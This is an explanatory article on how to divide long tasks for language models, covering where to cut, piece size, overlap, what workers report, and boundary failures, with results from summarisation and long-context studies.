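# Where to Cut a Task, and the Failures That Appear at the Boundaries

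## Subtasks, boundaries and why tasks are cut

Task decomposition means dividing a task that is too long or complex to do in one go, giving the parts to separate workers, and combining what they return. Encyclopedia editors and many systems built on language models work this way. Dividing a task can also introduce errors by putting two things that belong together in different parts.

For example, the model in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) summarised whole novels by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. In one passage of Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. The model was given only that passage, and it wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". The novel contains real proposals, including one from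 Mr Collins on the morning after a ball, so someone reading only the summaries would have had little reason to suspect that this one was invented.

This case illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. A *subtask* is a part of a task that a person or model does separately. Here each subtask was to summarise one passage. A *piece* is the stretch of text, or share of the work, that one subtask covers, which in this case is the passage. People who build search systems call it a chunk. A *boundary* is the place where one subtask ends and another begins. A *dependency* exists when one part of a task can't be done correctly without information from another part, as the meaning of "hand" depends on the dancing elsewhere in the chapter. A *severed dependency* is one whose two ends fall in different pieces. A *boundary failure* is an error that occurs because nobody supplies the missing information.

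A severed dependency need not do harm, because there are ways to supply what the piece lacks. One way is *carried context*, information from outside the piece that travels with it, such as a summary of what came before. Wu and colleagues carried forward as many earlier summaries as would fit, but these did not settle what the hand was for. Another way is *overlap*, text that appears both at the end of one piece and at the start of the next. Finally, the *merge step* combines the results of the subtasks into one. In the book system, this step summarised the summaries, in which a false proposal looked like any other event in the plot.

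### Reasons for cutting

The simplest reason to cut a task is that its text may not all fit in the model's *context window*, the largest amount of text the model can take in at once, including its own reply. Anthropic's developer guide *Context windows* likens it to working memory. The window is measured in *tokens*, the word fragments in which language models read and write. English runs to about 1.33 tokens per word, by the estimate of Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) in *You don't need long context*. In 2021 Wu and colleagues had a window of 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, so they had to cut up novels. Belcak and colleagues put *War and Peace* at about 753,000 tokens, and a current model such as Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. A company's archive still won't fit, but this reason mostly no longer applies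 to a single book, and people who still cut up books do so for other reasons.

One of those is accuracy. A model can read a text poorly even when it fits in the window, because accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect that Anthropic and others call context rot. Recent models have nearly overcome it on the simplest kind of work, finding a stated fact. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested 30 models on tasks whose answer appears nowhere in the text, such as following balls under cups through a long series of swaps or inferring a chess player's habits from past games. Models that scored similarly on recall scored differently on these tasks, and scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, even the leading commercial models often did no better than naive guessing at the cup game, though the instructions barred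 them from writing code to solve it.

Researchers disagree about why accuracy falls as context grows, and the answer affects what cutting a task can achieve. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, blame length itself. They padded exam questions to 30,000 tokens and found that one model, Llama 3.1 8B, could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems word for word, yet its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they used blank space as padding or hid the padding from the model altogether. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, blames the contents. Liu's models had to find a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821". Neutral filler around it barely affected the accuracy of four of the five models, up to 32,000 tokens for the one that Liu tested furthest. Filler in the same format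 as the evidence cut that model's accuracy to between 11% and 21%, and most of the loss came from sentences that gave the same river a different code. Liu also found that hiding the filler was itself harmful, lowering accuracy by 46 points when the same filler, left visible, had no effect.

Liu's models are very small by current standards, and blank padding badly hurt one of them on exam questions, so length may still do some of the harm. The two explanations imply different cuts. Any shorter piece helps if length does the harm, but if rival statements do, a cut helps only by putting them in different pieces. That cut breaks the dependency between the statements, so no worker can notice that the document contradicts itself.

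The amount of output a call must produce matters as well as the amount of input. *Every Edge Needs a Quote* (2026) describes a system that extracts facts about healthcare software from web pages, each with a supporting quotation. The share of quotations spliced together from separate bits of text was 6% when one call to the model had to report one fact, and 15% when it had to report four to seven.

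Cutting a task can also save computation and money. A model refers back to all earlier tokens to produce each new one, so later tokens take more computation. Belcak and colleagues measured three open-weight models on rented hardware and found that a generated token cost 3.6, 5.6 and 7 times as much with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000. Customers rarely notice because retail prices are usually flat per million tokens. When a model reads a text using dense attention, the standard mechanism, it compares every token with every earlier one, so the work on a text of *T* tokens grows roughly as *T*². Dividing the text into *n* equal pieces reduces the work to *n* × (*T*/*n*)², or *T*²/*n*. Ten pieces need about a tenth of the comparisons, before adding the work of carrying context between pieces and merging the results. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports a method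 of this general kind whose computation grows linearly with document length.

Cutting a task also saves time when the workers can work simultaneously. The work then takes as long as the slowest piece plus the merge, rather than the sum of all the pieces. This matters most for *agents*, language models that choose actions and use tools in a loop until they reach a goal. *Claude Fable*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in June 2026, describes agents that run for days, plan across stages and delegate to sub-agents.

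The last reason to cut a task is that people can judge small results faster. To judge a summary of a novel, a person has to read the novel first, which took the readers hired by Wu and colleagues more than 12 hours on average. Judging a summary of a short section against that section takes minutes. OpenAI's own account of the project, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), lists faster evaluation as the first advantage of decomposition, followed by the ability to trace an event in the summary back to its place in the book. Some small results can even be checked mechanically. In *Every Edge Needs a Quote*, an ordinary program compares the quotation with the text of the page, so no model has to decide whether the quotation appears there.

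*Factored Cognition*, by the research organisation Ought, takes the division of tasks almost as far as it can go. Ought asks the reader to imagine having 15 minutes to answer a question, with up to 100 fast copies of oneself to delegate to. Each copy also has 15 minutes and, in the next round, 100 copies of its own. *Factored cognition* means solving problems this way, through many small subtasks whose workers see little or nothing of the whole. Ought set out to explore whether hard thinking can be done like this.

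### Where a boundary can fall

The simplest rule is to cut at a fixed length, after a set number of words, pages or minutes. An audiobook on compact discs is cut this way when each disc runs until it is full, even if it stops mid-sentence. This rule requires no understanding of the material, but it takes the least account of dependencies. People usually compensate by making adjacent pieces overlap.

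Another option is to follow marked structure, the divisions that the author has already made, such as chapters, headings or paragraphs. The members of a book club do this when they take a chapter each. These boundaries are often good because authors tend to keep related things together, but chapters vary in length and some texts have no marks at all. In practice, people combine marked structure with cutting by size. Wu and colleagues aimed for pieces of similar size and moved the cuts towards line breaks and chapter ends where they could.

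A boundary can also go where the meaning changes. Someone taking minutes starts a new heading when the discussion moves from the budget to hiring, even though nobody announced a new item. A person or a model has to judge the content to place this kind of boundary, and can get it wrong.

The fourth kind of boundary is set by a *subgoal* rather than by a place in a text. A subgoal is an intermediate state or result on the way to the final goal, and the subtask ends when the worker reaches it. For example, a builder pours the foundations and lets the concrete set before anyone starts on the walls. This is often the natural way to cut tasks for agents, whose work consists more of actions than of reading. An agent might first reproduce a bug and then repair it. Cutting at a subgoal depends on someone being able to tell whether it has been met. If nobody checks the concrete, the walls may go up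 before it has set.

### How the subtasks fit together

Subtasks can be done in parallel when none depends on the others. For example, several teachers can each mark a share of the exam scripts, and one person can then compile the marks. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studies a system of this type. The system splits a long text into pieces of about equal length, gives each piece to a worker model, and has a manager model merge the answers. A planner model writes the instructions for the workers and the manager.

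In a tree, the results of merges are themselves merged. Votes in a national election, for example, are counted by polling station, then combined by district, then nationally. A tree can handle any amount of material because no merge has to combine more than a few results, but anything a low-level merge leaves out is lost to all the levels above it.

In a chain, each worker starts where the last one stopped. For example, nurses on successive shifts look after the same patient and write notes for whoever comes next. Passing on unfinished work and notes is called a *handoff*. The book system was a tree that also contained chains, because each summary drew on the ones before it.

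How well a chain works depends on whether the notes can hold what later workers need to know about the past. The cup game is an easy case because the next worker needs only the current positions of the balls, however many swaps have been made. Belcak and colleagues describe a hard case, in which an agent tosses coins, keeps notes of limited size, and at some point has to say how a particular early toss came out. With enough tosses, the notes are bound to lose some of the results. They propose keeping the full record outside the context window and letting the agent look things up, which works provided the agent realises there is something to look up.

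### Telling a boundary failure from other errors

Not every mistake in a divided task comes from the division. A worker can make an error on a piece that held everything it needed, and a merge step can spoil correct results. A boundary failure does come from the division, as an example from Xu and colleagues shows. The task is to find the second smallest number in a long list. Suppose one worker gets 3, 8 and 11 and another gets 5, 6 and 20, so the right answer is 5. If each worker reports the second smallest number in its own piece, the merge step receives 8 and 6. Both workers did exactly what they were told, but no merge step can recover 5 from those two numbers.

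The planner in their system avoids it by telling each worker to report its two smallest numbers. The merge step then has 3, 8, 5 and 6, which is enough. This changes what passes across the boundary, but not where the boundary is. The other errors can still occur. It is a worker error if the second worker overlooks the 5 and reports 6 and 20, and a merge error if the merge step receives all four correct numbers and answers 6.

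Xu and colleagues quantify this by dividing the whole system's score by the score of a perfect answer and splitting the ratio into three factors. The first is the share of the perfect score that the best possible merge could achieve if every worker did its subtask perfectly. Any loss here comes from the cut, including the limits it puts on what workers may report. The second is how close the actual merge step comes to that best merge, still given perfect worker results. The third is how much of the score remains when the workers' real results replace the perfect ones. If the factors were 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, the system would keep about 68% of the ideal score, and improving the workers could raise that to at most 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%.

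Perfect worker results are rarely available outside an experiment. A rougher test is to compare the divided system's result with the *uncut baseline*, the result of giving the whole task to one worker. If a model that receives the entire chapter gets the dance right, the cut is suspect. However, the longer text may cause errors of its own, and a good baseline score does not show which part of the divided system went wrong.

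Even the Austen example is partly a worker error. Wu and colleagues' guidelines told workers to put uncertainty in square brackets, as in "[maybe]", so an ideal worker could have written that he asks for her hand and marked the marriage as a guess. The model was overconfident in not doing so. But no worker could have learned from that passage alone that he was asking for a dance.

Checking piece by piece might not have caught the mistake either. Wu and colleagues told raters to judge each summary only against its direct input. At the upper levels, that input was itself a set of summaries, so once one of them reported a marriage proposal, a summary that repeated it was accurate by that rule.

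## Deciding whether to cut, and how large the pieces should be

Shorter pieces are easier to read accurately, but every boundary and merge can lose something. Xu and colleagues use their three factors to work out when the gain from cutting should outweigh the losses.

### Three losses that add up

Let *P* be the score of a perfect answer, *B* the score of the best possible merge of perfect worker reports, *M* the score of the actual merge of those same reports, and *A* the score of the whole system as it really runs. The factors for the cut, the merge and the workers, in that order, multiply to give the share of the ideal score that the system keeps:

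*A*/*P* = (*B*/*P*) × (*M*/*B*) × (*A*/*M*)

Taking the negative logarithm of each ratio turns the product into a sum of losses. A ratio of 1 gives a loss of 0, and smaller ratios give larger losses. In the earlier example, the ratios 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8 give losses of about 0.11 for the cut, 0.05 for the merge and 0.22 for the workers, or 0.38 in total. A sum makes it easier to examine how fast each loss grows as a text gets longer.

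The equation is an identity because *B* and *M* each appear once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so they cancel. It holds for any system with scores above zero, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can, however, test how the losses grow with length, and the general case for cutting rests on two assumptions about that growth.

### The length at which cutting wins

Xu and colleagues' proposition compares a strong model that reads the whole text with a divided system whose workers may be weaker. It assumes that the strong model's loss grows faster than linearly, so that its loss per token rises without limit as the text grows. It also assumes that the divided system uses pieces of a fixed size, and that the loss per piece, including its share of the loss from merging, stays below some constant. The number of pieces grows linearly with the length of the text, so the upper bound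 on the divided system's total loss does too. Beyond some length, the strong model's loss exceeds that bound, and the divided system scores higher.

As an invented example, let *x* be the length in hundreds of thousands of tokens, and suppose the loss is *x*² for the uncut text and 0.5*x* for the divided one. The losses are equal at 50,000 tokens. At 200,000 tokens they are 4 and 1, so the single model keeps 2% of the ideal score and the divided system keeps 37%. Cutting is much better here, but the result is still poor. The proposition also doesn't specify the crossover length, which could be longer than any real document.

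The assumption about the single model can't hold at every length on every test. On a test with four options, a model that guesses still scores about 0.25, so its loss levels off at about 1.4. The evidence is mixed over the lengths that Xu and colleagues measured. In one test, models had to look up the value for a given key in a long list of random pairs. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, was 1.00 up to 32,000 tokens, 0.91 at 64,000 and 0.15 at 128,000, so the last doubling of length multiplied its loss by 20. GPT-4o scored 1.00 at every length on this test, so cutting the task could not have improved its accuracy. When GPT-4o had to find a number of a given rank in a list, its accuracy fell from 0.54 at 64,000 tokens to 0.33 at 128,000. That multiplied its loss by 1.8, slightly less than the factor of 2 expected from linear growth.

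### What cutting did to texts of 128,000 tokens

Xu and colleagues then cut inputs of 128,000 tokens into pieces of between 1,000 and 64,000 tokens. They kept the pieces equal in length, without overlap, so that changes in the score would mainly reflect the length of a piece rather than the placing of the boundaries. These are some of the scores for Llama 3.1 70B, on scales from 0 to 1 that differ from task to task:

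| Task | 1,000-token pieces | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | Uncut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a key | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Finding a number by rank | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Answering open questions | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Summarising | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Naming a masked speaker | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

Looking up a key gained the most from cutting. Each pair is self-contained, so cutting the list loses no information unless a boundary splits the pair being looked up. Merging is also easy because only one worker has anything to report. The remaining errors are the workers' reading errors, and shorter pieces remove nearly all of them. With 64,000-token pieces, the system scored 0.91, the same as the model scored on an uncut list of that length.

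The open questions can require several facts from different parts of a text. Pieces of 1,000 tokens separate those facts, and the score fell below the 0.56 for the uncut text. Pieces of 16,000 tokens were long enough to hold more of the related facts and still short enough to read well, and the score reached 0.63. The 0.41 at 64,000 tokens is harder to explain, because two large pieces should break fewer dependencies than eight smaller ones, and each is still easier to read than the whole. The merge step may be the cause, but Xu and colleagues did not measure the three losses separately in these runs.

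In the last task, the model reads a script in which one character's name is masked and must identify the character. The clues lie in how the other characters talk to and about that person, often in scenes far apart. A worker given 1,000 tokens sees only a few exchanges and can report little that helps the merge step, so the cut itself causes most of the loss. The score recovered only when each worker had half the script, and overlapping adjacent pieces by 1,000 tokens didn't help. Even the uncut model was right only 18% of the time, so cutting worsened an already poor result.

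Cutting a task can also let a weaker model beat a stronger one. GPT-4o mini found the right number 55% of the time when the list was cut into pieces of 4,000 tokens, compared with 33% for GPT-4o with the whole list, provided the workers reported enough numbers for the merge step to find the right one. A divided system can therefore save money by using cheaper workers. At equal prices per token, it costs slightly more than a single model, because the workers together read the same number of tokens if their pieces don't overlap, and their reports and the merge add to the cost.

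### Choosing a piece size from a few documents

No piece size was best for every task. With Llama 3.1 70B alone, the best size was 16,000 tokens for the open questions, 8,000 for summaries and 4,000 for a set of multiple-choice questions. Someone building a divided system therefore has to find the best size for their own material, but trying every size on every document takes a lot of computation.

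To find a good size with less computation, Xu and colleagues suggest drawing a few documents at random for each candidate size, running the whole divided system on them, and averaging the scores. The size with the highest average is then used for everything else. With seven sizes and ten documents per size, this takes 70 runs, however large the collection. It requires sample documents with reference answers, or some other way to score the results.

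Xu and colleagues compared this search with an exhaustive one for three models on two tasks, the open questions and summarising. With three documents per size, the search found a best size in only one of the six cases, and the resulting score was as much as 0.08 below the best available. With five documents, it found a best size in four cases. With ten, it found one in five cases and scored 0.01 below the best in the other. On this evidence, three documents are too few, although Xu and colleagues describe the sizes chosen with three to five documents as near-optimal.

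A small sample works for choosing the piece size when scores rise to a clear peak and then fall as the pieces grow. Xu and colleagues expect that shape when the workers' reading errors dominate, and they chose the two test tasks for that reason. Scores on other tasks may not follow it. On the multiple-choice questions, Llama's score peaked at 0.46 with 4,000-token pieces, fell to 0.26 at 16,000 and rose again to 0.31 at 64,000, so a few unrepresentative documents could easily lead to the wrong choice.

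The search they describe also compares piece sizes only with one another. It would choose 64,000-token pieces for the masked-speaker task, where leaving the script whole works just as well. Adding the uncut text to the candidates fixes this but takes a few more runs.

### How newer models change the answer

The models in these experiments date from 2024, and since then models have improved most at looking things up in long texts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026, gives results for a test in which the model must find a particular one of eight similar items hidden in a long conversation. Astra scored 100% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on those of 512,000 to a million. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5% and 73.8%. Cutting up the longest conversations could therefore raise Sol's score by at most about 26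 points, and Astra's by less than four. The developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI "may have vanquished one of the ongoing challenges with long context processing" (Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*). For lookup with a model this good, accuracy is no longer much of a reason to cut a text that fits in the context window.

Tasks that require more than lookup still get harder with length. One test, GraphWalks, gives the model a long list of links between points in a network. Agentpedia, a site about AI coding tools, reports results for Anthropic's Mythos 5 on lists of up to a million tokens. Mythos scored 97.5 out of 100 at finding every point that links to a given one, but 79.4 at following links outward step by step, down from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens. Cutting the list would do little harm to the first task, which Mythos already does well, because each link can be checked separately and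 the merge step only has to pool the results. The model needs help with the second task, but a simple cut would break the path because the next link could be in any piece.

In general, a fall in uncut accuracy shows how much room there is for improvement, but not whether cutting would bring it. Cutting may not help if a task gets harder with length because its parts depend on one another.

Length alone doesn't determine how far accuracy falls either. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) kept their synthetic texts at about 128,000 tokens and varied the difficulty. Models had to find a run of consecutive words that met some condition. Several leading models of early 2026, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, did well on some of the basic versions. Accuracy fell when the words had to be in alphabetical order,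 which requires comparing neighbouring words instead of judging each one by itself. It fell further when the text also contained runs that were alphabetical except for two swapped words. In another version, the model had to return all the runs that met the condition instead of any one of them. Only one run did, so the correct answer was unchanged, but most models did much worse, although Opus improved. Someone who needs to know whether 128,000 tokens is too much for a model would have to test it on something close to the real task.

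Yen and colleagues, whose cup game several current models failed, also found that performance declines differently across tasks as length increases. Recall stayed fairly level between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while tracking a changing state got steadily worse. Learning a pattern from examples sometimes improved at moderate lengths, because there was more to learn from, before it declined. Small pieces would be a mistake for learning a pattern, since each worker would see too few examples. Tracking a state suits a chain of short pieces better. Raising the allowance for reasoning from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens often improved scores, but they levelled off after that, so giving the model more room to think was not a substitute for cutting.

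On other tasks, performance starts to fall at much shorter lengths. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses among given options, alongside two general language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. On one set of long documents, Jev's accuracy was 93.5% at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5% at around 20,000. The general models also lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens, and all three made least use of evidence near the middle of the text. *LOCA-bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks whose environments took increasing amounts of text to describe. Most exceeded 70% accuracy at 8,000 tokens, but the average fell quickly at longer lengths. By about 32,000 tokens, the leading commercial models had begun to widen their lead over the open ones. The length at which cutting a task might help can therefore be near 16,000 tokens for one job and beyond a million for another.

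Questions that the text doesn't answer need separate treatment. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all of them were less accurate at 128,000. Most lost accuracy partly because they more often invented answers about things the documents never mentioned. GLM 4.5 Air did so 3.4% of the time at 32,000 tokens and 12.4% at 128,000.

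If the longer text is cut into four, all four workers get the question, and each has its own 3.4% chance of inventing an answer. If those chances are independent, at least one worker will invent an answer 12.8% of the time, so the cut gains nothing unless the merge step can recognise the invented answer. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 42% on the shorter text and 54% on the longer, and with four workers the chance of at least one invented answer would be 88%. Cutting makes things worse at this length even though the loss per piece is bounded, as the proposition assumes.

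### Letting the model divide its own input

In all of Xu and colleagues' experiments, the piece size was fixed before any worker started reading. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, leave the decision to the model. Their system stores the input as a variable in a programming environment and gives the model only the input's length, its opening and instructions for accessing the rest. The model then writes code to look at parts of the input, cut it up, and call a language model on the pieces, in a loop if necessary. The results are also stored in variables, so a program can combine thousands of them without putting them all into one context window.

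Two of the tests allow a clean comparison between recursive models and an uncut baseline. In OOLONG, the model gets about 131,000 tokens of short questions and must classify each one by type, then combine those judgements into an answer. GPT-5 scored 44 with the whole input and 56 as a recursive model that delegated pieces to the smaller GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, went from 36 to 48. OOLONG-Pairs is only 32,000 tokens long but asks for all the pairs of entries that meet some condition. Both models scored 0.1 with the whole input. As recursive models, GPT-5 scored 58 and Qwen3-Coder 23. The remaining tests in the main comparison included inputs too long for the models' context windows, so the uncut scores on those tests are weak evidence of how well the models read.

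Cutting OOLONG-Pairs can lose almost nothing in the merge, even though almost any two pieces have to be compared, because the workers return what the comparison needs, as in the second-smallest-number example. A worker can determine an entry's type from that entry alone, and once the program has all the types, it can check every pair exactly. The uncut baseline also had a disadvantage unrelated to reading, since the lists of pairs can be very long and a recursive model can assemble an output longer than its own window.

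Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that could write code but could not call a model on the pieces, which helps separate the benefit of cutting the task from the benefit of running code. On OOLONG, GPT-5 scored 36 in this version, below its uncut score, so the whole gain came from delegating the reading. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored 44, so code alone provided most of the improvement and delegation added 14 points. Without other models to judge the entries, the program had to rely on cruder signs such as keywords.

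Across tests that ranged from about 8,000 to a million tokens, the recursive version of GPT-5 consistently beat the ordinary one beyond about 16,000 tokens. The crossover would probably be higher for a model that reads long texts better than GPT-5, which dates from 2025. Recursion raised the average cost on OOLONG from 14 to 43 cents per task. A minority of runs that had trouble finding an answer drove up the average, and the median recursive run across the tests was cheaper than the median ordinary one.

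Models don't always divide their work well without guidance. On OOLONG, runs often recovered from a bad first division, but the first attempt still affected the final score. Including examples of successful divisions in the instructions improved both the first attempt and the final score, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. Letting the delegated workers divide their pieces further raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58 to 76. The same change lowered Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG from 48 to 26, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to mistakes in its code that spread to the workers below.

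The effect of guidance was clearest on LongCoT-mini, a set of hard problems with interdependent subproblems, which require long reasoning rather than long input. GPT-5.2 solved 39% of the problems normally and 51% as a recursive model, but its score fell from 26% to 6% on mathematics and from 40% to 11% on computer science. With hints about how to break the problems down, the recursive model scored 32% on mathematics, 46% on computer science, and 66% overall.

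## Choosing the boundary and what passes across it

The size of the pieces roughly determines how many boundaries there will be, but not where they should fall. One way to place them is to list the dependencies in the material, weight each by the harm its loss would do, and cut where the total weight of the broken dependencies is smallest. The context passed across the boundaries then has to supply what those broken dependencies would have provided.

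### Cutting where the least is lost

Suppose two workers are to share a text of four passages, A, B, C and D. B depends heavily on A (weight 5), C slightly on B (1) and D heavily on C (4). D also refers back to something in A (2). There are three places to cut:

| Cut | Severed dependencies | Severed weight |
|---|---|---|
| After A | A–B (5), A–D (2) | 7 |
| After B | B–C (1), A–D (2) | 3 |
| After C | C–D (4), A–D (2) | 6 |

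The best cut is after B. The A–D link adds 2 to every total because A comes first and D last, so it doesn't affect where to cut. But the worker who gets C and D must receive a note with the relevant part of A. The note can also cover the B–C link if that link merits a sentence.

The weights are estimates of how likely a worker is to need the information and how bad the result would be without it. They should also reflect how easily the information fits in a note. If B depends on A only because A defines a term that B uses in every line, a one-sentence definition gives B all it needs from A, and the weight of that dependency drops from 5 to almost nothing. The dependencies broken by cutting after A then have a total weight of about 2, which makes it the best cut. A long argument is harder to fit in a note, so it is better to keep it inside one piece.

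Set a limit on piece size before looking for the smallest total, because leaving the text whole severs nothing and cutting off the last footnote severs hardly anything. With more than two pieces, the totals for single cuts can't be added together, because one dependency can cross several cuts and would be counted more than once. For example, cutting after both B and C severs B–C, C–D and A–D, a total weight of 7 rather than 3 + 6, because A–D crosses both cuts.

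Listing the dependencies is the laborious part. A text of 100 passages has 4,950 pairs, which is too many to weigh one by one, so the method is practical only if most of the weights are close to zero.

### Rooms, cubicles and hidden decisions

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist Herbert Simon (1962) proposed an "empty world hypothesis", that most things are only weakly connected with most other things. He described systems whose parts interact weakly as nearly decomposable.

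His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within each room are about equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building has nearly the same temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and over the long run the other rooms affect it only through their overall temperature. Once the cubicles have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

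The best place to divide this building is at the walls between rooms, because few strong links cross them and a single number summarises what does cross. A cut through the middle of a room would sever strong links, and anyone studying half the room would need frequent readings from the other half.

Simon also noted an exception in economies, where most industries deal closely with only a few others but consumption is strongly linked to nearly all of them. Many documents have a part like that, such as the definitions in a contract or the cast list of a play. No boundary isolates it, so every worker should get a copy.

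Software designers face a similar choice when they divide a program into modules, the parts that different people write. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) compares two ways to divide the same small program. The program makes an index by repeatedly moving the first word of each line to the end, then listing all the versions alphabetically. For example, "time and tide" also appears as "and tide time" and "tide time and", so a reader can find the line under any of its words.

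The first division follows the steps of the processing. One module reads the lines, another makes the shifted versions, a third alphabetises them and a fourth prints the result. According to Parnas, this is roughly what most programmers would propose. In the second division, each module hides one design decision from the rest. Only the line-storage module, for example, contains the details of how the program stores characters, and the other modules get characters by calling its functions. Parnas then considered what a programmer would have to rewrite after changing various decisions:

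| Decision that changes | Modules affected when divided by steps | Modules affected when divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Input format | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifted lines instead of storing them | Shifting, alphabetising, output | Shifting |
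| Alphabetising everything in advance | Alphabetising, output | Alphabetising |

Every processing step depends on the storage format, so dividing the program by steps spreads that dependency across all the pieces, while dividing it by decisions keeps it inside one. The two finished programs could run identically, because the divisions differ only in what each programmer has to know while writing. Dividing by decisions also lets people start working separately much sooner, since they need to agree only on the names and inputs of some functions and not on detailed table formats.

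Parnas concluded that it is almost always wrong to divide a program by starting from a flowchart. He recommended starting from a list of the decisions that are difficult or likely to change. His evidence is thin by modern standards, mainly one program that a good programmer could write in a week or two. He said it was a subjective judgement that the version divided his way is easier to understand. That version also runs more slowly unless the programmer takes special measures, because control passes between modules so often. If a task is done only once and every format is fixed in advance, the main advantage of his method disappears. That advantage matters more when workers make decisions as they go, as coding agents do when they write parts that must fit together.

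He also found a mistake in his own second design. The specification of the shifting module fixed the order of the shifted lines, although the other modules didn't need a fixed order. This ruled out a version that produced the lines alphabetically from the start. A boundary can therefore pass too much information as well as too little.

### What overlap can save

People who cut at a fixed length usually have no list of dependencies and rely on overlap instead. To work out how many dependencies overlap can keep within a single piece, let each piece be *L* tokens long and share *o* tokens with the next, so that a new piece starts every *L* − *o* tokens. Let *d* be the length of text that a dependency spans, and suppose the cuts fall at random.

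A piece holds the whole dependency only if the dependency starts within the first *L* − *d* tokens of the piece. For spans between *o* and *L*, this means that *L* − *d* out of every *L* − *o* starting positions are safe. The chance that the cuts sever the dependency is therefore

1 − (*L* − *d*)/(*L* − *o*) = (*d* − *o*)/(*L* − *o*)

If the span is no longer than the overlap, every starting position is safe. If it is longer than a piece, none is.

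With pieces of 4,000 tokens, a dependency that spans 2,000 tokens has a 50% chance of being cut without overlap and a 33% chance with an overlap of 1,000 tokens. For a span of 3,500 tokens, the same overlap lowers the chance only from 88% to 83%. It makes no difference for a span of 10,000 tokens, which can't fit in one piece.

This overlap also makes the workers read about a third more text. To ensure that a 2,000-token span is never split, the overlap would have to be 2,000 tokens, and the workers would read almost everything twice. Pieces of 6,000 tokens with no overlap also have a 33% chance of splitting that span, without any repeated reading. Overlap is therefore most useful when the workers can't read longer pieces accurately.

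Xu and colleagues repeated some of their runs with Llama 3.1 70B using an overlap of 1,000 tokens. The scores without and with overlap were:

| Task | 4,000-token pieces | 16,000-token pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a key | 0.99 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Answering open questions | 0.55 → 0.53 | 0.63 → 0.54 |
| Summarising | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.24 → 0.25 |
| Naming a masked speaker | 0.05 → 0.05 | 0.07 → 0.07 |

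The formula fits the first and last rows. Cuts rarely separate a key from its value, and the overlap prevents those few cases. The clues to a speaker's identity are often too far apart for this overlap to help. But the formula can't explain why the score on open questions fell from 0.63 to 0.54, since on average fewer dependencies are severed with overlap. Xu and colleagues suggest that overlap can give the merge step redundant or conflicting information. They give no margins of error, so chance may also have played a part.

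Whether overlapping text causes errors depends on what the workers return and how the merge step uses it. If the workers count how often a name appears and the merge step adds up their counts, every mention in an overlap is counted twice. Overlap doesn't affect a search for the largest number, because reporting that number twice doesn't change the answer.

### What each worker has to return

A good report can make up for a cut that separates related things. In the search for the second-smallest number, each worker returned its two smallest. With the pieces [2, 9, 14], [3, 8, 11] and [5, 12, 6], the merge step gets 2, 9, 3, 8, 5 and 6, which include the answer, 3. If each worker returned only its second-smallest number, the merge step would get 9, 8 and 6 and couldn't find the answer.

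The two smallest numbers from each piece are always enough to find the second smallest in the whole list. A number with two smaller ones in its own piece has at least two smaller ones in the whole list, so it can't be the second smallest. By the same reasoning, finding the tenth smallest takes the ten smallest numbers from each piece, however long the pieces are.

A bad rule can pass a test by luck. If each worker returned only its smallest number, the merge step would get 2, 3 and 5 and correctly answer 3. This rule would fail if 2 and 3 were in the same piece, which happens only a quarter of the time when nine numbers are split at random into three pieces of three. Even the good rule can fail if the pieces overlap. If the 2 were in two pieces, the merge step would receive it twice and might answer 2, unless the workers also reported each number's position in the list.

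*Data Cube* (Gray et al., 1997) classifies calculations by how much information they need from each piece of the data. A total or a maximum needs one number per piece. An average needs two, the sum and the count, because averaging the pieces' averages can give the wrong answer. For example, the pieces [1, 1, 1, 1] and [6] have averages of 1 and 6, which average to 3.5, but the average of all five numbers is 2. For some calculations, including the median and the most frequent value, no fixed amount of information per piece is enough.

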